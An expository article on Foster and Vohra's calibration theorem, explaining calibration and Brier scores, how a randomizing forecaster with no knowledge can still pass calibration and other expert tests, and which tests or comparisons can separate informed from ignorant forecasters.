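# Foster–Vohra calibration: why being calibrated does not prove expertise

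## What calibration measures and why it looks like a test of expertise

Calibration is a standard for judging forecasters who give probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p they use, the fraction of events that happen among those given probability p is close to p. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Meteorologists check their forecasts this way, and researchers apply the same check to prediction markets and political pundits. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1991 report, published in 1998 as *Asymptotic Calibration*, that a forecaster can guarantee calibration while knowing nothing about the events.

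Calibration addresses a general difficulty with checking probabilities. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) opens by asking whether a forecaster who gave a 25% chance of rain was in error if it rained. One day's weather cannot settle this, because a 25% event should happen one time in four. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) points out that tomorrow's outcome cannot prove a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 wrong, but a long record can. Suppose the forecaster says 25% on 400 days. If the chance of rain really is 25% each day, the number of wet days will nearly always be between 75 and 125, so 200 wet days would mean that the forecasts were wrong.

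### Scoring a record

To score a whole record, sort the events into bins, one for each number the forecaster used. Let n(p) be how many times the forecaster said p, f(p) the fraction of those events that happened, and N the total number of forecasts. The calibration score K is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency:

K = Σ (n(p)/N) × (f(p) − p)²

A score of 0 is perfect. Kolassa gives a small record of 64 forecasts that shows the arithmetic:

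| Forecast p | Times used | Times it happened | Frequency f | Gap f − p | Times used × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

The last column sums to 0.7375, and dividing by 64 gives K ≈ 0.012. Two thirds of that comes from the top row, where the forecaster called eight events impossible and two of them happened. The gaps in the middle rows are smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Even someone who stated the true probability every time would rarely score exactly 0 on a record this short.

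The method works only if the forecaster repeats probabilities. If a forecaster never gives the same probability twice, every bin holds a single event, every frequency is 0 or 1, and K is meaningless. Foster and Vohra therefore restrict the forecaster to a fixed, finite list of probabilities. This is a minor restriction, since many weather forecasters already round to one decimal place.

Calibration is useful in itself. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule in every city, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without first studying the local forecaster. But treating calibration as proof that the forecaster understands the weather is a further step.

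### Why an expert passes

The reason for that step comes from a theorem in Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which considers someone who forecasts every day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An informed forecaster is one who knows the true probability of each next outcome, given the past. For such a forecaster, Dawid's theorem implies that, with probability one, the long-run frequency of rain on days when the forecast is close to p will also be close to p, for every p that keeps coming up.

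When an informed forecaster says 30%, the error, meaning the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast, is +0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7. Its expected value is zero whatever happened on earlier days, because the forecast already takes the past into account. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so the average error over n such days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. To prove that the average error goes to zero with probability one, Dawid divides the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds the results. The variance of this sum stays bounded, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. A martingale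 with bounded variance converges, which implies that the plain average goes to zero.

The argument holds even if the days are dependent, differ from one another, or the climate drifts. It also holds for days picked by any rule, not just those grouped by forecast, as long as the rule picks each day before that day's outcome is known. For example, the rule could pick days that follow a wet day.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a forecaster who knows all earlier outcomes should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the expectation holds only under further conditions. For example, a forecaster may give a party a 70% chance in each of fifty districts on the eve of an election. Every one of those probabilities could be right, and the party could still win twenty districts or forty-eight instead of the expected thirty-five, because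 the same polling error can affect every district.

Dawid himself was interested in what forecasters must believe about themselves. In his original theorem the probabilities are the forecaster's own, so anyone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Dawid found this awkward for the theory of rational belief. The theorem guarantees actual calibration only if the forecaster's probabilities are true. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane noted that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on every even-numbered day has perfectly consistent beliefs, even though they will soon turn out to be wrong.

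### From "experts pass" to "those who pass are experts"

The theorem makes calibration tests attractive to a tester. Pomatto observes in *Calibration and Approachability* that a calibration test carries no risk of rejecting an expert who knows the true law of the data, and that the tester needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, not a theory of the subject. Foster and Vohra say such a test "passes the truth", meaning that an informed forecaster passes it with high probability, whatever the true probabilities are.

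Experience seems to support the theorem. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American weather forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. Other forecasters are poorly calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote, studied ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. He found that optimists had given 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% came true, and pessimists had given 70% to bleak scenarios, of which 12% came true.

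Passing a calibration test does not prove expertise, though it is very natural to think so because experts pass and some confident but ignorant forecasters fail. Inferring expertise from a pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the fact that informed forecasters are calibrated does not imply that calibrated forecasters are informed. Dawid's theorem limits the chance of failing a real expert (type I error) but not the chance of passing an ignorant forecaster (type II error), and the strength of a pass as evidence depends on both. If informed forecasters pass 99 times in 100 and ignorant ones 5 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds that the forecaster is informed by about twenty. If ignorant ones also pass 99 times in 100, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

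Dawid saw that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, because a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain will also be calibrated. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

### Sorting and labelling

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) illustrates the point with a place where it rains every odd day and stays dry every even day. The sure forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while the constant forecaster says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. For the sure forecaster, K is always 0. For the constant forecaster, K is 0 after every even day and 1/(4t²) after t days when t is odd, which shrinks rapidly as t grows. Yet only the sure forecaster tells people which days it will rain.

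Unlike calibration, the Brier score, B, distinguishes the two forecasters. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The sure forecaster gets 0, and the constant forecaster, who is off by 0.5 every day, gets 0.25.

The Brier score contains K, plus something K leaves out. Take one bin, in which the forecaster said p and a fraction f of the events happened. The events that happened each cost (1 − p)², and the others each cost p². The average cost in the bin is therefore

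f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (f − p)² + f(1 − f)

as multiplying out both sides confirms. The term (f − p)² is the bin's squared calibration gap. The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcomes within the bin. Averaging over all the bins, each weighted by how often the forecaster used it, gives

B = K + R

where R, the refinement score, is the average variance of outcomes among events with the same forecast. Meteorologists have known this identity since the 1960s and 1970s, and Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that a version of it holds for every proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. That the Brier score is one follows from the same line of algebra: put the true probability q in place of f, and the expected cost is (q − p)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

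Foster and Hart treat the two parts as separate tasks. A forecaster sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a probability. K depends on whether the labels match the frequencies. R depends only on the sorting, so relabelling the bins doesn't change it. R is low when each bin holds days that turned out alike.

Their third case shows how far apart the jobs can come. Let a timid forecaster in the same town say 75% on odd days and 25% on even days:

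| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The timid forecaster is miscalibrated, since it always rains after a 75% forecast and never after a 25% one. This forecaster would fail a calibration test that the constant forecaster would pass, but has separated the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly. Anyone who kept the record for a week could learn to read "75%" as "rain", whereas a record of constant 50% forecasts wouldn't help predict which days will be rainy. The timid forecaster's Brier score is a quarter of the constant forecaster's, and lower scores are better.

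Expertise therefore shows up mostly in R. When the weather is less regular, an expert might notice that rain tends to last exactly two days, so that a second wet day follows a first with probability 90%. If the expert forecasts 90% on the days after a first wet day, those days form their own bin with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, well below the 0.25 of a coin toss. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone.

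R has a catch of its own, which is that it also depends on how hard the events are. If rain really is an independent coin toss each day, R will be close to 0.25 over a long record for everyone, informed or not. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, saying 2% every day earns an R of about 0.02 with no sorting at all. Forecasting practice deals with this by comparing R with the variance of the events as a whole. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the usual form, which Allan Murphy introduced in 1973:

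B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

"Reliability" here is K, so a low number means a reliable forecaster. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the event's overall frequency, or base rate. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's frequency and b. Comparing this decomposition with B = K + R gives R = uncertainty − resolution. Kolassa's 64 forecasts have an uncertainty of 0.249 and a resolution of 0.061, so R is 0.188, and adding K gives a Brier score of 0.199. The desert forecaster and the constant forecaster both have a resolution of 0. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution.

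A short record makes even resolution look better than it is. Outcomes in a bin with few events can look uniform by chance, and a bin with only one event has no variance. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that splitting a score into reliability and resolution on a finite record gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that better labels could achieve.

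### The tester and the forecaster

A defender of calibration as a test of expertise can still reply that the constant forecaster in the alternating town had to know that half the days are wet. That is only a little knowledge, but perhaps a calibrated record proves at least that much.

Theorists study this question as an encounter between a tester and a forecaster, named Alice and Bob in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009). Alice knows nothing about what produces the outcomes and assumes nothing about it. Bob claims to know, and if that is true he is an informed forecaster. Otherwise he is an ignorant forecaster, who knows the test and the past record but not what produces the outcomes, and who wants to pass anyway. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the large literature on ignorant forecasters.

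Alice wants a test that Bob passes if he is informed and fails if he is ignorant. Dawid's theorem shows that an informed Bob passes the calibration test. An ignorant Bob can't just forecast the base rate, because he doesn't know it. There may not even be one, since wet decades can follow dry ones without the frequency of rain ever converging. He can still guarantee a calibrated record if he is allowed to choose some of his forecasts at random.

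## How a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated

If Bob knows nothing, he needs the random choice because no fixed rule can keep him calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. A fixed rule determines each forecast from the past record, so anyone who knows the rule and the record can work out today's forecast in advance. Suppose Nature does this and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then always rains after a forecast of 30% and never after one of 60%. Every forecast Bob uses differs by at least 50 percentage points from the frequency of rain on the days he uses it, so K is at least 0.25 for any fixed rule.

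Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, published the first version of this argument in reply to Dawid, who had doubted that any consistent set of beliefs could guarantee calibration but had not ruled it out. In Oakes's version, Nature still leaves rain partly to chance, but the probability of rain never equals the forecast. For example, it is 90% after a forecast of 40%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%. Dawid gave the simpler 50% rule in his printed comment. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

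Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every fixed rule fails on "typical" sequences, in a topological sense. After any finite record, however good, Nature can still spoil the calibration by following the 50% rule for long enough. This doesn't make failure probable, since real weather may never behave that way, but Bob knows nothing about the weather, so he can't rule it out.

### The theorem and its conditions

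Foster and Vohra let the forecaster choose forecasts at random. The rule now uses the past record to set the odds of each forecast, such as a one-in-three chance of saying 40% and a two-in-three chance of saying 50%. Nature may know the rule, today's odds, and all past forecasts and outcomes, but must choose today's weather without knowing today's draw. Then, for any ε > 0, some randomized rule makes K less than ε with probability greater than 1 − ε once the record is long enough, whatever Nature does. That probability comes from the forecaster's own random draws, so the theorem assumes nothing about the weather. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration cannot distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true distribution.

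Randomizing helps because using a randomized rule amounts to picking one of many fixed rules at random. An adversary can choose a sequence of outcomes that makes any one fixed rule miscalibrated, but it is harder to find a sequence that does this to many of them at once.

The draw has to stay hidden until Nature has moved, or the 50% rule would work as before. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls forecasts "leaky" when the other side sees them before acting. Leaks don't matter for rain, because forecasts don't affect the weather, but they can matter when the forecast concerns a person's decision. A minister who reads that there is a 20% chance of a resignation this month can resign because of it. Bob also has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone who publishes fifty election forecasts on the same evening cannot use one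 result to correct the next forecast, so the theorem does not cover them.

Many people found the result hard to believe. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because it "cannot be true", and that *Biometrika* did not publish it until seven years after the first report.

### A proof that the rule exists

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, and Foster and Vohra included it in their paper. It relies on John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers games where two players each have finitely many plans. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among plans at random. If one player has a good reply to every mixed strategy the other could announce, the theorem implies that this player also has a single mixed strategy that is good against all of them, even without an announcement.

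Forecasting becomes a finite game if the number of days is fixed and only eleven forecasts are allowed: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Suppose Nature announces its mixed strategy. Each day Bob can then calculate the chance of rain, given the record so far, and round it to the nearest 10%. He says 70% when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, luck should move the frequency of rain at most 5 points outside that range, so it will lie between 60% and 80%, within 10 points of the forecast. The same is true of every other forecast he uses often, and the ones he rarely uses hardly affect the score.

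So Bob has a good reply to every strategy Nature could announce. The minimax theorem implies that he also has a single randomized rule that is good against all of them, so he doesn't need to know Nature's strategy.

Because the game is finite and Bob may draw lots, if every strategy has a good reply, then one reply is good against every strategy. In general, this inference is usually a mistake. Hart compares it to concluding that because every child has a mother, someone is the mother of all children. It also fails here if Bob can't draw lots, because no fixed rule is calibrated on all sequences of wet and dry days, even though for any given sequence some fixed rule gets every day right.

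Hart also works out how many forecasts Bob needs. His measure of error is the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency, whereas K averages the squared gap. K always lies between the square of Hart's measure and the measure itself. With N evenly spaced forecasts, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error. After T days, luck adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. N³ forecasts are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for one point. The number is a cube because each of the N different forecasts must be used about N² times for its frequency to settle to within 1/N.

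These numbers come from the case where Bob knows Nature's strategy and rounds the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, Bob can guarantee the same numbers even if he knows nothing.

The proof doesn't provide a usable rule, because the forecaster would have to mix too many fixed plans. For only ten days and eleven possible forecasts, Foster and Vohra count 11¹⁰²³ plans, a number with more than a thousand digits.

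### Procedures that Bob could follow

*An Easier Way to Calibrate* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) replaces this enormous game with a small one each day. Bob's total error so far is the sum, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain on the days he used it, multiplied by the number of those days. Dividing this total by the number of days played gives K. Bob starts by using every forecast M times, regardless of the weather. From then on he treats each day as a separate game in which he picks a forecast, Nature picks rain or no rain, and he loses whatever the day adds to the total error.

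If Bob knew today's chance of rain, he could give the nearest available forecast. Fudenberg and Levine show that the expected penalty would then rise by at most 1/(M + 1) plus the square of the largest rounding error. The first term is small because one more day barely changes a frequency based on at least M days. By the minimax theorem, Bob can do equally well without knowing the chance of rain if he picks his forecast at random with the right probabilities. If forecasts are ten points apart, he can find these probabilities each morning by solving a small game with eleven forecasts and two outcomes, rain or no rain. With M = 99, the penalty then rises by at most 0.01 + 0.0025 a day on average, so K eventually falls to about 0.0125 or less.

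Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a procedure simple enough to do by hand. In the smallest version, Bob can forecast only a 25% or 75% chance of rain. He wants it to rain on at most half of the days when he says 25% and on at least half of the days when he says 75%. If one forecast already meets its condition, he says that one.

Suppose that after 100 days neither does. Bob has said 25% on 60 days, and it rained on 36 of them, which is 6 more than the boundary allows. He has said 75% on 40 days, and it rained on 17 of them, which is 3 too few. It has rained more often after the low forecast than after the high one.

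Either kind of weather can repair part of this record. A wet day brings the 75% count closer to its boundary if he says 75%, but makes the 25% count worse if he says 25%. A dry day does the opposite. Bob balances the two by making the odds inversely proportional to the errors, so he says 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3. (Readers who check the paper should take the weights from its proof, because the indices in the printed rule are off by one.) Each day moves one count by half a day relative to the boundary:

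| Weather | Forecast drawn | Probability | Error before and after | First-order change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 25% | 1/3 | 6 → 6.5 | +6 |
| Rain | 75% | 2/3 | 3 → 2.5 | −3 |
| Dry | 25% | 1/3 | 6 → 5.5 | −6 |
| Dry | 75% | 2/3 | 3 → 3.5 | +3 |

If it rains, the expected change is 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0. If it stays dry, the expected change is −1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 0.

The first-order change leaves out the square of the half-day step, which adds 0.25 in each row. The sum of the squared errors therefore grows by at most 0.25 a day on average, and its expected value after 10,000 days is at most 2,500. Neither count should then be more than about 50 days on the wrong side of its boundary, or 0.5% of the record. By comparison, if Bob said 25% every day and it always rained, the error would be 5,000 days.

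Foster and Hart call this "forecast-hedging". They say "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the procedure corrects the past record and isn't meant to predict tomorrow's weather.

Two forecasts give only crude calibration, since it could still rain on half of the days with a 25% forecast. Foster therefore divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and uses their midpoints as forecasts. A frequency inside the right interval is then at most 1/(2m) from the forecast, which is 25 percentage points with two forecasts, 5 with ten and half a point with a hundred. Bob still draws at random only between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 64.5% and 65.5%, so a listener would hardly notice the randomization, which in Foster's words "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

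### How quickly ignorance can pass

Computer scientists usually measure the total absolute error. For each forecast value, they take the absolute difference between the number of events that happened and the number the forecasts implied, then add up these differences. Dividing the total by the number of forecasts T gives Hart's average gap, so his bound corresponds to a total error of order T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where this exponent comes from. A grid of m forecast values causes a rounding error of order T/m, while the error from luck is of order √(mT). The two are roughly equal when m is about T^(1/3), and each is then of order T^(2/3).

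Nobody improved on T^(2/3) for more than two decades. Then Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, without saying how much smaller. Their proof, like Hart's, showed only that a suitable rule exists. Zhang then found one that a computer can run in a reasonable time. Dai and Fishelson (2026) obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

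Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecasting method can guarantee a total error smaller than order T^0.54389. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, the classical upper bound on total error is 10,000, the new upper bound is about 9,500 and the lower bound is about 1,800. Averaged over the forecasts, these are 1%, 0.95% and 0.18%.

A tester cannot use the lower bound to detect ignorant forecasters by failing anyone whose error shrinks too slowly, because the bound applies to informed forecasters too. Dagan and colleagues construct a single probability distribution over sequences of outcomes on which every forecaster, even one who knows the distribution, has an expected error of at least that order.

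Bob needs to draw lots only because the usual score treats 49.9% and 50.1% as entirely different forecasts. This weakens another possible defence of calibration tests, that real forecasters do not draw lots. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, point out that a forecaster who always says 50% has no error if half the days are wet, but that adding a different tiny amount to each forecast raises the total error to order T.

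Smooth calibration error avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts. Each day gets a weight that changes only gradually with the forecast, and the error is the largest weighted sum of differences between outcome and forecast that any such weighting can produce. An error at 49.9% can then cancel an opposite error at 50.1%.

With pooling, a fixed rule can succeed. Suppose Nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and Bob alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. It then rains every other day, which matches forecasts of about 50%. Foster and Hart prove that fixed rules can guarantee pooled calibration in general, even when Nature sees each forecast before acting. Pooling also lets a forecaster who knows nothing pass faster. Earlier work had shown that a forecaster can keep the total smooth error over T forecasts to order √T, and Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can do better against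 every Nature. For a million forecasts, √T is 1,000, or an average error of 0.1% per forecast, again ignoring constant factors.

### Calibration without accuracy

The theorem guarantees a low K but not a low Brier score. The constant forecaster in the alternating town, for example, was calibrated but had a Brier score of 0.25.

The variance of yes-or-no outcomes is never more than 0.25, so R is at most 0.25. Since B = K + R and a calibrated forecaster's K is close to zero, calibration guarantees only that the Brier score is at most slightly above 0.25. Anyone can score exactly 0.25 on any sequence by saying 50% every day, without randomizing or keeping records. Foster and Hart (2023) observe that the theorem casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

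A forecaster with a calibrated record may still be knowledgeable, since the theorem doesn't show how any particular person made their forecasts. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart discuss well-known forecasters with good calibration and say they are not implying that these people consciously hedge. They argue that good calibration should not be surprising because it is so easy to achieve. They suggest looking for signs of hedging in actual records by checking whether forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones.

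## Which tests can tell an expert from an impostor

Alice could make the calibration test harder. If she checked odd and even days separately, the constant forecaster in the alternating town would fail. But Foster and Vohra give a weather pattern for which this check is not enough: two dry days, then two wet days, repeating. Half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, so a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on both. To catch the constant forecaster here, Alice has to check the days that follow two dry days, when it always rains.

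A checking rule picks out days, before their weather is known, for a separate calibration check. It might pick days that follow two dry days, or days whose number is prime. By Dawid's theorem, informed forecasters pass all such checks in the long run. Foster and Vohra report that ignorant forecasters can pass them too. Lehrer proved this in 2001 for rules based on past weather, and Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved it in 2003 for rules that also sort the days by forecast. Alice may use any countable collection of rules, including the collection of all rules that a computer program could apply.

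A tester can't apply every conceivable rule for selecting days, because for any weather record, some rule happens to pick only wet days. Even an informed forecaster who rightly said 50% on those days would fail that check.

Some tests are very easy to beat. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider one that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Bob adds up his forecasts and counts the rainy days. He forecasts 100% when his forecast total is below the count, 0% when it is above and 50% when they are equal. The two never differ by more than half a day, so Bob passes without randomizing, even if every forecast after the first is wrong.

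### Why no other test works either

Switching from calibration to another kind of test won't help Alice if the new test ends after a fixed number of days. Sandroni (2003) proved this in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. Suppose an informed forecaster passes such a test with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability at least 1 − ε, on every sequence of outcomes.

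The proof treats the test as a game. Nature picks a probability law, meaning a rule that fixes the chance of rain after every possible record, and Bob picks a way of forecasting. Suppose Bob knows that Nature will toss a fair coin to choose between a wet climate, with an 80% chance of rain every day, and a dry climate, with a 20% chance. Without knowing how the coin landed, he can calculate that the chance of rain on the first day is 50%. If that day is wet, the probability of the wet climate rises to 80%, so the chance of rain on the second day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. He can calculate the chance of rain after every possible record in the same way, and these chances together form a probability law.

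The same is true of any lottery over laws. Alice's test passes the truth under every law, including the combined one, so Bob passes with probability at least 1 − ε if he forecasts from the combined law. He therefore has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could announce. As in Hart's proof for calibration, a minimax theorem then gives him a single randomized strategy that works against every law, even if Nature announces nothing. Some laws make a single sequence of weather certain, so the strategy works on every sequence.

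The proof uses only the facts that the test has a deadline and that it passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A one-day test shows the difficulty. If Bob says the chance of rain is 50%, Alice has to pass him whether or not it rains, because rejecting him in either case would mean rejecting an informed forecaster half the time when the chance really is 50%.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help if Bob can guess the odds with which Alice chooses it. If every test she might choose is likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then so is a random choice among them, and the theorem still applies. Secrecy has some value if Bob can't guess her odds. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example with two days of weather and therefore four possible records. Alice secretly picks one of the four, and rejects Bob only if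 that record occurs and he had given it a probability below 5/8. Bob can't give 5/8 to more than one record at a time. Whatever lottery he uses, for at least one of Alice's four choices, his chance of passing is at most 1/4 if that record occurs. But these tests guarantee even an informed forecaster only a 3/8 chance of passing.

Removing the deadline doesn't help Alice either. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests that can reject Bob at any time and never have to declare a pass, as long as they don't use his predictions for later days. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended it to tests of daily forecasts that are decided using the entire infinite record, which covers practically any test someone could write down. Shmaya's one exception depends on the axiom of choice and gives Alice no procedure to follow.

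### Asking for the whole theory

Every way around these results has a drawback. In one, Alice sets no deadline and asks Bob at the start for a whole theory, which gives a forecast for each day after every possible record. She can then use predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" even if tomorrow turns out dry.

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, showed that there is a test of whole theories that passes the true theory but fails every randomized strategy on some sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in 2009 without that assumption.

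Their test starts from a fixed list of weather sequences, such as all those that stay dry from some day onward. Alice picks a day for each sequence on the list. Weather is a near-match if it agrees with the sequence up to that day but departs from it later. She picks the days late enough that, according to Bob's theory, the total probability of a near-match to anything on the list is at most 1/2. She repeats this with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and rejects the theory if the actual weather is a near-match at every limit. If the theory is true, the probability that she rejects it is zero. But any finite record can continue in a way that leads to rejection. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, whatever odds Bob uses to draw his theory, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail.

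One version of the test rejects theories after finitely many days, but Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Bob can, with high probability, delay rejection for as many days as he likes under any test that passes the true theory. They cut the test off at the day Bob has chosen. This gives the test a deadline, so the minimax argument applies again. If Bob plans to last a million days, Alice needs more than a million days of data. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that their test can catch an ignorant forecaster, not that it is likely to, even with unlimited data.

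### Ruling out theories in advance

Alice can do better if she already knows something about the weather. Without such knowledge, even a sensible-looking test can pass an impostor almost every time. Suppose Alice passes Bob if he gave the actual weather of the next ten days a higher probability than a fair coin would have. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how to beat this kind of test. There are 1,024 possible records, and the coin gives each a probability of 1/1,024. Bob picks one record at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He fails only if the record he ruled out occurs, which has a probability of 1/1,024.

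Now suppose Alice knows that the town has either the wet or the dry climate from the earlier example, and immediately rejects any other theory. Bob must announce 80% every day or 20% every day. He can no longer use the combined law, which gives 50% on the first day and 68% after a wet day, because Alice would reject it. However he randomizes between the two allowed theories, he picks one of them with probability at most 1/2. If that one is true, then with a long record Alice will reject him at least about half of the time. With a hundred clearly different climates, his guaranteed chance of passing would fall to about 1%.

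Pomatto turns this idea into a general condition. Alice can test forecasters within a set of laws exactly when some lottery over the set gives a combined law that enough data would almost certainly distinguish from every law in the set. She then passes Bob if his forecasts gave the actual record a higher probability than the combined law did. This works, for example, if she knows that the chance of rain each day depends only on whether it rained the day before.

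Olszewski and Sandroni show that Alice may only need to exclude theories whose forecasts stay too close to 50%, like the one Bob used to beat the coin. *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) instead restricts the laws to those under which a forecaster eventually learns enough that new data has little effect on long-range predictions. Bob has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and Alice tests that prediction.

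But Alice's assumptions may exclude the true law, in which case she immediately rejects an informed forecaster. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, considers a tester who starts with beliefs about how likely the different laws are. This tester also rejects some informed forecasters, but only where the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway.

### Comparing forecasters

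Alice needs no such knowledge if she has two forecasters and one of them is informed. Suppose that every morning Nature secretly tosses a coin and sets the chance of rain to either 80% or 20%. Carol sees the result of the toss and forecasts accordingly. Bob doesn't see it and says 50% every day. Alice multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and divides Carol's product by Bob's to get the likelihood ratio:

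| Day | Weather | Carol's forecast | Carol's probability for what happened | Bob's probability for what happened | Likelihood ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Dry | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 3 | Wet | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.10 |
| 4 | Dry | 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 5 | Dry | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.62 |

If Alice initially thought each of them equally likely to be the informed one, she should now put the probability that it is Carol at 2.62/3.62, or 72%. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) ranks forecasters by this number. Five days of forecasts are weak evidence, but the ratio grows quickly. After 30 days, Carol would typically have been on the right side of 50% on 24 of them, which gives a ratio of about 325 to 1.

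Bob can't prevent this by forecasting cleverly. If the true chance of rain is q and he forecasts b, the ratio of his product to Carol's is multiplied by b/q with probability q, and by (1 − b)/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q. The expected factor is b + (1 − b) = 1 for any b. The expected ratio stays at 1, so the chance that Bob's product is at least 20 times Carol's on any given day is at most 1 in 20.

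Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a likelihood comparison can identify the informed forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed number of days, unless the rival's forecasts are close to the informed ones on nearly every day, in which case the rival is about as useful. They also explain why Sandroni's argument fails when two forecasters are compared. A test of Bob alone has to accept his 50% forecasts, because a secret coin toss that sets the chance of rain at 80% or 20% gives a 50% chance overall. If Carol also forecasts and knows the result of the toss, Alice can see that Carol does better.

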